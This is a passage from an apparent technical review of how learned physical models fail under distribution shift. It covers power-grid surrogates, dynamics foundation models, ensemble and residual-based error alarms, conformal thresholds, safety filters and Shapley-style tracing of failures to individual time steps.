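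In-Context Whitening, the method proposed by Jolotia and Pareek, corrects the output without retraining the network. During training, the network learns to predict a standardised output $\hat z$, from which they have removed the average and the correlations found on the intact grid. After an outage, a conventional solver calculates a few hundred cases on the new topology. The method computes their mean $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ and converts the prediction back to physical units:

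$$\hat y = \Sigma_{\text{new}}^{1/2}\,\hat z + \mu_{\text{new}}.$$

Most of the improvement comes from updating the mean. For a plain network with two lines out, updating only the mean reduced the overall error by about 95%, compared with about 96% for updating the full covariance. The outage mainly shifted all the answers by a nearly constant amount, at least for demands within about 20% of normal.

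The solved cases take time to produce, and each topology needs its own set. An operator could prepare them in advance for every single-line outage, but a grid with 186 lines has 17,205 possible two-line outages. The tests included only outages that left the grid connected and the power flow solvable, so they excluded some of the most dangerous outages.

### Outages combined with changes in demand

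A real grid can lose a line in winter when its model was trained mostly on summer data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations of topology and demand changes on a 14-bus grid with 50 topologies. The demand patterns were synthetic rather than seasonal records, and included higher, lower, more variable and more uneven loads.

Liu, Stiasny and colleagues checked whether the power flows calculated from eight neural networks' voltage predictions were physically consistent. This is a harder test than voltage accuracy because flows depend on small differences between voltages. If a line has $B = 1{,}000$ MW per radian and the voltage angles at its ends differ by 3°, it carries about 52 MW. An error of 1° at one end changes the calculated flow by about 17 MW, or a third.

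With new topologies and similar demand, between 9.6% and 21.8% of each network's predictions met the "practical" standard. When both topology and demand changed, none of the eight networks' predictions met that standard, and between 4.9% and 42.2% of each network's predictions met a "relaxed" one. Two networks trained with physics-based losses were among the lowest, at 4.9%.

Even the practical standard is lenient. As written, its formula allows a typical power imbalance at a bus of up to twice the typical load, and the relaxed standard allows up to eight times the typical load. Passing either standard is therefore only weak evidence that a prediction is usable. Failing the practical standard every time is serious.

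The experiment is weaker evidence that the combination itself causes the collapse, because the combined test used only the 20 topologies furthest from the original, while the topology test used all 50. The more distant topologies could explain part of the drop. Training on all 50 topologies raised the best network's score on the relaxed standard to 94.9%, but that score was measured on topologies in the training data.

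### Different descriptions of the same grid

A model's answer can also change when the grid hasn't. *Metamorphic testing* checks for this by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, renumbering the buses in a data file should renumber the answers without changing their values.

*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026) defines 13 such transformations for AC optimal power flow. Some change only labels or conventions, such as the direction in which the file lists a line or the bus used as the angle reference. Others change how the file records the grid without changing the electrical problem, for example by replacing one generator record with two smaller ones or adding an empty device.

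All 17 model configurations failed at least six of the 13 tests, and each still failed at least four when the tolerance was a thousand times looser. Fifteen were untrained, with random coefficients, so their failures come from their designs rather than from training. In a summary across five grids, the two trained models, GridSFM and LUMINA, failed the same tests as their untrained versions.

Reordering the rows of the data file changed the cost of GridSFM's predicted generation by a median of 23.4% of the optimal cost. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair traced the differences largely to the preprocessing, which included an indexing bug and a step that turned numerical noise in near-zero flows into a positive or negative sign. They have not yet tested a repaired model. The predictions already violated the AC constraints, so the cost changes don't represent real losses. A discrepancy alone also doesn't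 prove that either answer is physically invalid, because an AC problem can have more than one valid solution.

These failures matter for studies of distribution shift because an outage can also change the order or numbering of records in a file. Some of the error afterward could come from the new file layout instead of the new physics. Training on transformed files reduced the median discrepancy in all four models that Peng and Jagadeesan Nair tried, but the remaining discrepancies were at least 563 times the tolerance.

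### Predicting the seconds after a disturbance

Dynamic models answer questions such as whether generators will stay in step after a short circuit. In a simplified form, the rotor angle $\delta_i$ of generator $i$ follows the *swing equation*

$$M_i \ddot\delta_i = P_{m,i} - P_{e,i} - D_i \dot\delta_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the rotor's inertia, $P_{m,i}$ the mechanical power driving it, $P_{e,i}$ the electrical power it delivers and $D_i$ the damping. A short circuit reduces the electrical power, so the rotor speeds up. If the rotors drift too far apart, the generators lose synchronism. According to Li, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models*, MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, repeats its transient-stability analysis about every 15 minutes.

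Engineers train a *foundation model* on many grids so that they can adapt it to another. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues developed one called DynGridFM in *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (2026). They trained it on nine grid configurations with 4 to 26 generators and adapted it to a 140-bus grid with 48 generators. Each simulation lasted ten seconds and included a short circuit or a sudden change in load.

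The median normalised squared error was between 0.0007 and 0.010 on the training grids and 0.064 on the new one. If the error was normalised by the size of the true response, as is usual, the typical error was about 3 to 10% of that response on the training grids and 25% on the new grid. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the new grid was harder because it had nearly twice as many generators as the largest training grid and some component parameters outside the training range.

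The model was tested on the new grid after further training on 400 simulations of it, so the result doesn't show how well the model works on a grid it has no data from. Pretraining did reduce the data needed. With 64 simulations of the new grid, the adapted model matched a model trained from scratch on 128.

DynGridFM is designed to limit compounding error. It converts the grid's initial condition to an internal state $Z(0)$ and calculates later states as $Z(t) = e^{\mathcal K t} Z(0)$. The form of the matrix $\mathcal K$ ensures that differences between internal states shrink over time. But an error in $\mathcal K$ can still cause prediction errors that accumulate. If the grid oscillates once a second and the model's frequency is 1% too high, the prediction is a tenth of a cycle early after ten seconds. The shrinking internal state may also make a disturbance that keeps growing hard to represent.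 The dataset includes cases in which generators lose synchronism, but a median error doesn't measure how well the model predicts those cases.

Li and colleagues tested LASS-ODE-Power, a model that predicts the course of a disturbance from its start. They pretrained it on more than 40 gigabytes of trajectories from various dynamical systems and adapted it using about one gigabyte of power-system data. On a 39-bus grid, they compared its errors at one bus that had some trajectories in the adaptation data and at three buses that had none. After an increase in load, the squared error was 0.0070 at the first bus and 0.0255 to 0.0348 at the other three, about four to five times as large. The model's error was still lower than that of three general time-series models.

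The three buses that Li and colleagues call "zero-shot" cases are on the same grid as the familiar bus. Frequencies at different buses of one grid tend to move together, so predicting them is much easier than predicting frequencies on an unfamiliar grid. The experiments also don't show how prediction errors would affect an operator's actions, because neither foundation model was part of a controller.

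### Correcting an operator's simulator

Another approach keeps the operator's physics simulator and trains a network to predict its errors, much as the DIII-D researchers used a Gaussian process to correct their plasma model. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, write the corrected prediction as

$$\hat x_{k+1} = S_{\text{op}}(\hat x_k) + R_\theta(W_k).$$

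Here $S_{\text{op}}$ is the operator's simulator and $R_\theta$ is the learned correction, based on a window of recent data $W_k$. The network has less to learn than a full surrogate would because the simulator already provides most of the answer.

They tested the method on a 68-bus grid, using a second simulation as the "actual" grid. In one example, the actual grid had a damping coefficient of 0.05 instead of the 0.15 in the operator's simulator, along with lower inertia and different inverter settings. It therefore oscillated in ways the simulator did not predict. After training on 1,000 ten-second disturbances, the best network reduced the overall error by 88%.

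To limit compounding error, each network predicted half a second at a time from the previous second of data. It then used its own predictions as input for the next half-second.

Mukherjee and colleagues then changed the actual grid again and retrained the networks on only 50 new disturbances. With most of their earlier layers frozen and some old data mixed in, the networks reduced the simulator's error on the changed grid by 77 to 85%. The transformer, which had been the most accurate of the three networks before the change, was the least accurate afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of the transformer had failed to capture the new oscillation frequencies, so the researchers had to add a small extra network to the model. Accuracy on the original grid was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would adapt.

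The disturbances were sudden changes in load. Both versions of the grid used the same types of equations and differed mainly in their parameters, but a real grid may contain equipment missing from the simulator. The method also requires engineers to reproduce each recorded event in the simulator with the right starting conditions and topology. If they get these wrong, the network will learn to correct mistakes in the reconstruction instead of errors in the simulator.

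### Missing data from stressed grids

When Zhao and colleagues generated data for DynGridFM, the power flow failed to converge in 26% of attempts, mostly at high load. They replaced these scenarios with new ones. They meant to sample loads evenly from 80 to 120% of normal, but the dataset has fewer examples near the top of that range. If every discarded case had come from the highest loads, the data would stop at about 110%. The real cut-off is probably less sharp and may differ between grids.

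When a solver fails to converge, it may have missed an existing solution, or there may be no solution because the grid can't deliver that much power. For a single line without losses and with fixed voltages at both ends, the AC equation is $P = P_{\max}\sin\delta$, where $\delta$ is the angle difference, and it has no solution above $P_{\max}$. The angle also becomes more sensitive to load near that limit. Raising the flow by 1% of $P_{\max}$ increases the angle by about 0.7° at half of the maximum and 1.9° at 95% of it. Discarding difficult cases can therefore remove data near the limit, where it is most needed.

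The filter applies only to the state before the disturbance. Zhao and colleagues kept the simulations in which generators lost synchronism, so the dataset contains unstable outcomes, but fewer that begin from a heavily loaded grid.

Other studies have similar gaps. *ML-OPF-Bench* kept only cases with a converged and feasible solution, and *Beyond Accuracy* kept its changes in demand moderate so that the power flow would converge. Their error figures therefore describe grids that have a valid solution. When a grid has no valid solution, a conventional solver's failure to converge is a warning, but a surrogate still returns voltages that may look normal. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair recommend keeping failed cases in benchmark records. Researchers could also label these cases and test whether a model recognises them.

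### The public record on outages

As of early December 2026, investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any outage to a learned model. Reports on two recent large outages gave other causes. The final report on the 28 April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, blamed voltage control (Duman, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). In Wyoming, a report on a November outage that cut power to 250,000 homes and businesses pointed to inadequate communication during maintenance (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role*).

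News accounts of a few outages are weak evidence that learned models have never contributed to one. A learned forecast or recommendation could influence an operator's decision without appearing in a public summary of the causes. There may also be no known cases because learned models are seldom used for direct control, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that they would be safe in that role.

The use of learned grid models is likely to grow. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). New York has audited its utilities' use of AI, and regulators there said that increasing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

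## How can a controller notice that its model is wrong?

Before a controller acts, it can check whether several models agree about a plan, or whether the plan leads to states unlike the training data. These checks can prevent a bad action, but they rely on learned models that may also be wrong. After acting, the controller can compare its model's prediction with the measured result. This comparison is more reliable, but it comes only after the action and covers only the action taken. The evidence in this section comes from theorems, simulated robots and cars, recorded traffic and one set of trials on a real robot arm.

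### Disagreement among an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained to make the same prediction from different random starting points or different samples of the data. If $M$ models predict the next states $\hat f_1(s,a),\dots,\hat f_M(s,a)$, with average $\bar f(s,a)$, their disagreement is

$$u(s,a) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \lVert \hat f_i(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\rVert^2 .$$

Models in an ensemble tend to make similar predictions where training data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so engineers use their disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A planner can compute this disagreement at every step of a rollout, and several methods penalise plans where it is high.

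A short calculation shows what disagreement leaves out. If $s'$ is the true next state, then

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \lVert \hat f_i - s'\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f - s'\rVert^2 + u .$$

The left side is the models' average squared error, and $u$ is the part they don't share. A large $u$ means that at least some of the models are wrong, but the shared error, $\lVert \bar f - s'\rVert^2$, can be any size even when $u$ is small.

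Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three DINO-WM-type predictors and measured how well their disagreement tracks real errors on PushT. They also trained a separate network to convert compressed states into block positions, so that they could express errors in pixels. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error one step ahead in familiar conditions, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout.

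In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step rollouts of Dreamer-type models on four simulated tasks and measured disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error kept growing. They attribute this to an *attractor*, a tendency of the predicted states to drift towards regions well covered by the training data even when the real system does not. The predictors then give similar predictions from a state that the real system isn't in. Predicted rewards were also systematically too high. In DINO-WM, by contrast, Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept rising along the rollout, but it was still a poor guide to which errors were larger.

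### Novelty of the planned trajectory

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data a predicted state is. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) added one to the world model DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder on the encoded images from DINO-WM's training set. This network compresses its input into a small code and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar states more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the squared reconstruction error $r(z)$ can serve as the score.

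The planner works by the cross-entropy method described earlier. For each candidate plan, it predicts the states $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_T$, scores each one and computes the total cost

$$L = \lVert \hat z_T - z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2 + w\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(\hat z_i),$$

with both terms averaged over the components of the state. Because it keeps the plans with the lowest total cost, the search moves away from unfamiliar states.

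Jing and Boularias tested this in simulation with a robot arm that moved a pile of particles, a rope or a cloth. They kept the training sets small, at 100 recorded trajectories for the particles and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. The table shows how each weight changed the average distance between the final and desired arrangements, compared with planning without the novelty score. A negative figure is an improvement:

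| Task | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | +8% | −7% | −6% | −1% |
| Rope | −27% | −18% | −16% | −7% |
| Cloth | −20% | −42% | −11% | −34% |

The best result for each task somewhat overstates how much the score helps, because the main comparison uses a different weight for the rope than for the other two tasks. Each figure also averages only five scenes, and the cloth results rise and fall as the weight changes. Still, the score helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and non-zero weight.

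The autoencoder receives only the predicted state, not the action that led to it, so its novelty score stays low if the world model wrongly predicts that an unusual action leads to an ordinary state. The attractor in Dreamer-type models could cause this mistake. A novelty score based on images also does not detect a change in friction or weight that leaves the scene looking the same.

### Comparing the prediction with the measurement

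Once the controller has acted, it can compute the *residual*, which is the one-step error as its sensors measure it:

$$e_{t+1} = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat f(s_t,a_t)\rVert .$$

The residual reflects any error that affects the step just taken, whether the cause is missing data, changed physics or a faulty sensor. The cause can't be identified from the residual alone, which also includes ordinary randomness.

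Models that predict probabilities allow a related measure called *surprise*. A Dreamer model computes one distribution for its internal state $z_t$ from the history $h_t$ alone, and another after it has encoded the new observation $x_t$. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\big\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big].$$

If both distributions were Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, this would equal the squared difference between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. Surprise would then be a squared residual measured relative to the model's predicted spread.

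*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses surprise to filter out bad sensor data. Its method, WISER, has one version for several sensors and another for a single sensor. In the first, the controller looks for the combination of inputs that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. Randomly removing sensors during training prepares the DreamerV3 model for this. In the CARLA driving simulator, the method kept rewards high when glare, blockage, delay and other faults corrupted up to five sensors, though at least one sensor always worked.

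With a single camera, the controller checks how well the world model reconstructs each image. It accepts the image if the reconstruction error is less than five standard deviations above its normal average. Otherwise it cleans the image and tests it again. If the image still fails, the controller ignores it and continues from the model's prediction until an acceptable image arrives. On a four-lane driving task, this method scored higher than the alternatives for every type of noise tested. Corrupting more frames did more harm than corrupting each frame more strongly.

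Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied the single-camera method, without a controller, to Nvidia's video model Cosmos Predict 2.5. When three-quarters of the input frames were corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810.

When a sensor reading conflicts with the model's prediction, WISER always uses the prediction. This is right when glare blinds a camera. But if the model mispredicts how the car moves on an icy road, a correct reading of the car's position would also conflict with the prediction, and the controller could discard the evidence that its model is wrong. While the controller ignores the camera, nothing corrects the model's rollout, so its errors can compound.

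### Setting a threshold from held-out errors

To raise an alarm, a controller needs a threshold for these signals. *Calibration* means choosing it so that normal operation exceeds it as often as the designer intends. *Conformal prediction* does this without assuming any particular distribution of errors. In its simplest form, *split conformal prediction*, the engineer fits the model to one part of the data and computes its errors $S_1,\dots,S_n$ on the rest. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where

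$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With 199 held-out errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 190th smallest error. If the new error comes from the same source as the held-out ones, and their order carries no information, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 95%, called the *coverage*. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a bad model gets a larger threshold.

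The guarantee holds on average over all conditions. If a tenth of the hours are frosty, a 95% threshold for the house could cover 99% of the errors in mild hours and only 59% in frosty ones.

Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, give the fullest recent treatment for dynamics models. They begin from the fact that many systems, after running for a long time, visit their states with stable frequencies, known as an *invariant distribution*. Held-out errors sampled independently from that distribution are a fair guide to later one-step errors. For rollouts, they combine the threshold with the recursion derived earlier, $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + S_k$, where $S_k$ is the one-step error at step $k$. With probability at least $1 - k\alpha$, the error at every step $j$ up to $k$ satisfies

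$$e_j \le q\,\frac{L^j-1}{L-1}.$$

The house has $L = 0.95$. Suppose its threshold is 0.2 °C at $\alpha = 0.025$. After five hours the limit is 0.9 °C, with a guarantee of 87.5% for the whole period. After 24 hours the limit is 2.8 °C and the guarantee is 40%. A designer who wants 90% for the whole day would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.004, which requires a larger threshold.

### When held-out errors are a poor guide

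Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues tested the choice of calibration data on a simulated system that rotates steadily and receives a large kick in 2.2% of its positions. A linear model can't represent the kicks. The target coverage was 97.5%:

| Source of the held-out errors | Average coverage | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples from long-run operation | 97.5% | 0.2 points |
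| Independent samples from a region without kicks | 95.4% | 0.2 points |
| Consecutive steps from long-run operation | 92.5% | 7.1 points |
| Consecutive steps from an unusual starting state | 81.5% | 13.7 points |

Over five-step rollouts, the propagated limit contained the whole path 89.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% when the one-step threshold was reused at every step. Its average width was 0.386, while a method that calibrates the worst error along the path covered 97.5% of paths with an average width of 3.014. However, coverage measures how often errors exceed the threshold, not how large those errors are. Kicks occur in 2.2% of steps, so an allowance of 2.5% lets the threshold exclude them. About 11% of five-step paths include a kick, which matches the 10.9% that the limit missed.

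Correlation in time is often less harmful than these figures suggest. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why split conformal prediction often works well on records where each error resembles the last. In their main example, the loss of coverage is proportional to how long the dependence lasts divided by the number of held-out errors. If errors in the house were linked over 10 hours and the owner had 1,000 hours of records, the loss would be on the order of one percentage point. That loss is an average over many possible sets of records. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, show that very strong dependence changes how the coverage in a particular test period varies around the average.

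A shift between calibration and use is more serious. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) gives the possible loss of coverage as

$$\sum_i w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S_i, S_{\text{new}}),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on each held-out error and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new error. At a distance of 0.2, a guarantee of 95% could fall to 75%. Giving more weight to errors recorded in similar conditions can reduce the loss. To do this well, the engineer has to know how the conditions have changed, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate when there are many variables.

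Changing the policy can also weaken the guarantee. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues point out that a new policy can alter the invariant distribution and so invalidate the old threshold.

### Adjusting the safety value during use

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, adjust the threshold while the robot is running. Their method is a *safety filter*, which lets the robot follow its normal policy unless the predicted next state looks too dangerous. The filter uses a learned safety value $V(z)$, which is negative if no actions from state $z$ can prevent failure. Because $V$ is trained inside the world model, it can inherit the model's errors.

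At each step, the filter encodes the new observation and computes the residual $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$. It sets $\mathrm{err}_t$ to 1 if the residual exceeds the current threshold $q_t$ and to 0 otherwise, then adjusts the permitted miss rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With Cao and Bansal's settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when a fifth of the steps are misses. The new threshold $q_{t+1}$ is roughly the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of the residuals so far, so a run of misses raises it. Next, the filter searches all states within that distance of the next predicted state for the lowest safety value:

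$$\bar V = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \,\le\, \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})} V(z).$$

The cap $q_{\max}$, chosen using separate trajectories, keeps the search from reaching meaningless states. If $\bar V$ falls to or below a set threshold, a safety policy takes over.

Without the cap, this updating rule keeps the long-run miss rate near $\alpha$ whatever the source of the data. For these settings, the rate over $T$ steps is within $17/T$ of 20%, so it could reach 37% over 100 steps (about seven seconds on the real robot) but no more than 21.7% over 1,000. With the cap and the settings from the hardware trials, the guarantee is much weaker: the miss rate is at most 45% plus the same $17/T$, with a probability of 75%. The guarantee also doesn't prevent misses from happening at the most dangerous moments.

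In a simulated driving test, Cao and Bansal trained the world model without a slippery zone that makes the car move 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the zone, the residual rose sharply and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. A competing filter, UNISafe, relied on ensemble disagreement, which stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal used a real robot arm to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Over 480 runs, they replayed recorded throws under four filters and counted the failures each prevented. All four prevented many failures in familiar conditions. When the tomato was jerked out suddenly, UNISafe and the new method both did well. When camera images arrived ten steps late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as the new method. The replays followed recorded actions, so they don't show how a robot would finish its task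 after a filter intervened. In a closed-loop simulation of another task, the new method left more episodes unfinished under shift because the normal policy had not learned to resume.

Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. An irreversible mistake could happen before the first large residual. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends online thresholds to whole planning horizons for models that keep learning, but its coverage guarantee is also a long-run one.

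### A residual alarm for the heated house

The house example shows how the choice of alarm affects the delay. Suppose the hourly residual (measured temperature minus predicted temperature) normally follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and residuals from different hours are independent. It is 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, and the owner wants to know when the house is colder than predicted.

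A simple alarm goes off when one reading is more than 0.3 °C colder than the model predicted. This happens by chance in 0.135% of hours, or about once every 741 hours. Setting a threshold for such a rare alarm by split conformal prediction would require at least 740 held-out errors, about a month of hourly records. With only 740, the threshold would be the largest of those errors.

Another alarm accumulates small errors. Statisticians call it CUSUM, for cumulative sum. With $\hat T_t$ as the predicted temperature and $T_t$ as the measured one, it computes

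$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + (\hat T_t - T_t) - 0.05\big)$$

and goes off when $C_t$ exceeds 0.48 °C. Subtracting 0.05 each hour pulls the total back towards zero in normal operation.

The table compares the alarms for three faults. In the first, the heater suddenly delivers 1 kW when the controller requests 2 kW, which makes the house 0.5 °C colder than predicted after an hour. In the second, someone leaves the loft hatch open and heat loss rises by 10%, which produces a residual of −0.1 °C. In the third, damp insulation increases heat loss by 1% of its original value every day.

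| | Single reading | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 31 days | 32 days |
| Delay for the heater fault | 1 hour | 1.6 hours |
| Delay for the open hatch | 44 hours | 10 hours |
| Delay for the damp insulation | 6.5 days | between 4 and 5 days |

The delays are averages and include alarms that would have gone off by chance. The single-reading alarm is slightly faster for a large fault, but the cumulative alarm is much faster for a small one. If the owner recalculated the normal error every few days, the slow drift might become part of the normal error and set off neither alarm.

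Raising the cumulative threshold to 0.60 °C would extend the average time between false alarms from 32 days to 107, while the delay in detecting the open hatch would grow only from 10 hours to 12. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) gives a general version of this result for a related alarm. As the threshold rises, the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially, while the paper's upper bound on the delay grows only linearly.

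The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If half of each hour's error carried over to the next, for example because the model ignores sunshine, the cumulative alarm could go off falsely every few days or more often. The single-reading alarm would give false alarms at the same average rate as before, but in clusters.

A monitor that averages one false alarm a month will almost certainly raise at least one over a four-month winter. Some monitors instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested several of these on 148 simulated cases in which the model was still valid, with 300 runs per case. In every case, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the chosen limit.

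### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Suppose five models of a house put its hourly heat loss at 4.8 to 5.2% of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. On a night at −15 °C, their predictions for the next hour differ by at most 0.14 °C. But if severe cold opens gaps around the windows and the true loss is 6%, the house will be at least 0.28 °C colder than any of them predicts. All five assume that heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference, and all learned from the same mild winter, so they would agree just as closely whether or not the gaps had opened.

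Khan and Šiljak found the same problem when they changed the physics of PushT. They compared each altered run with an identical run without the change, using one-step predictions from real images. A value of 1 in the table means no change:

| Change | Error in block position | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
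| Unexpected 80-pixel shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the residual flagged 85% of the shoves and disagreement flagged 6%. On the slippery floor, disagreement flagged only 2% of runs, fewer than when nothing had changed.

Khan and Šiljak traced this to how little the predictors used past images. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one removed all evidence of how the block was moving, but changed the one-step error by less than 3% on the slippery floor. In the training data, the block moved only while the agent pushed it, so training did little to teach the predictors about sliding. An ensemble with more varied starting points would not help if every member failed to use the same evidence. The ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model, but the released model also failed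 to use the motion.

### Actions that the controller never tries

A residual tests the model's prediction only for the action that the controller carried out. If the heater breaks in July, when the planner never turns it on, the residual stays normal until autumn.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested untried actions by running several of them in both a simulator and a world model from the same starting state, then comparing the effects. In one test, three LeWM models predicted how short motor pulses would change the speed of a simulated running robot five steps later. All three were less accurate than simply predicting no effect. However, the overall predicted change in the models' compressed state pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The part representing speed was almost unrelated to the true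 effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. An alarm based on overall error could therefore have missed the failure.

Five models of another type avoided the severe version of this failure on the same task, and only one of three LeWM models showed it on another task. The test needs a simulator that can return to the same state. On a real plant, engineers can instead make small, deliberate changes, as Google's engineers did with data-centre cooling, but only within limits that are safe even if the model is wrong.

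### Harmless novelty

Some changes make inputs unfamiliar without affecting the physics. When Khan and Šiljak changed only the lighting in PushT, disagreement rose by 13%, more than it did for any of their physical changes. A controller that relied on disagreement would therefore have been more cautious under the new lighting than under altered physics.

False alarms reduce performance, even when the fallback is safe. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures under distribution shift, but it often classified harmless states as unfamiliar, and the robot stalled. In their survey of safe world models, Wang and colleagues recommend that tests report unnecessary interventions and lost performance as well as missed events, and that they include cases where alerts are delayed or backup controllers are unavailable.

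Normal errors can also vary in ways that look like a fault. Guo and Su found that errors in predicting the paths of nearby vehicles switch between a low and a high level in ordinary traffic. Their alarm therefore compares the pattern of consecutive errors with the normal pattern, so that routine switching does not set it off. They tested it on three traffic datasets, shifting the recorded vehicle positions by about half a metre on average to imitate hazards such as snow. At a similar false-alarm rate, it cut the detection delay by 15 to 35% compared with the best existing alarm of this kind.

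## How can a failure be traced to the error that caused it?

An alarm can show that a model is wrong, but it doesn't identify the error that caused a particular failure. Every step of a rollout contains some error, most of these errors don't affect the result, and those that do can cause damage much later. For example, a house may be cold at seven in the morning because the planner relied on a bad prediction at midnight and decided not to preheat. The evidence for methods of tracing these errors comes from theorems and from tests in video games, small artificial worlds, and simulated robots and cars.

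### Dividing the transfer gap among time steps

Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, used the video game Pong to show how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. A trained policy scored 21 points in the normal game but 15 in an altered version, where the screen went black at 15 of about 1,860 steps. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, affected the score, and the effect of the first appeared 64 steps later. Ranking the steps by how wrong the image looked would not identify these two, because all 15 blackouts look equally wrong.

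Their method, counterfactual debugging, borrows from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here each time step is a player. The method replays a recorded run, but at a chosen set of steps $Z$ it replaces the real transition with the one the model predicts. Let $Y(Z)$ be the resulting return. With no replacements this is the real return, and with every step replaced it is the return in the model, so the difference between the two is the transfer gap. A step's share of the gap is its *Shapley value*, the average change in return when that step joins the set, taken over every order in which the $T$ steps could join:

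$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[Y(Z\cup\{t\}) - Y(Z)\big].$$

An invented example with only two steps, A and B, shows the calculation:

| Steps that use the model's transition | Return |
|---|---|
| None (the real run) | 15 |
| A | 18 |
| B | 17 |
| A and B | 21 |

Changing A first adds 3 points, and then changing B adds another 3. Changing B first adds 2 points, and then changing A adds 4. A's share is therefore $(3+4)/2 = 3.5$ and B's is $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$, which add up to the gap of 6. Testing each step separately would account for only 5 points, because the last point appears only when both steps change. A step that never affects the return gets a share of zero.

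A replacement can move the replay off the recorded path, and the model must then generate the rest of the run. The method therefore needs only one recorded run, the policy, and a model that can start from the recorded states. It never has to reset the real environment, which matters for equipment such as a fusion device. Because the model generates what wasn't recorded, the shares explain why the result differed from the model's prediction, but not what the real system would have done in states it never reached.

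### Searching a long record

A run of $T$ steps has $2^T$ possible sets of replacements. For the Pong game, that number has 560 digits. Li and colleagues use a recursive search to avoid testing every set. They split the run in half, treat each half as a single player and compute its share. They then discard any block whose share is almost zero, split the remaining blocks in half and repeat. When two steps are responsible, at most two blocks remain after each round. Splitting them gives at most four blocks, and therefore at most 16 sets to test. The search reached single steps after 11 rounds and 156 rollouts.

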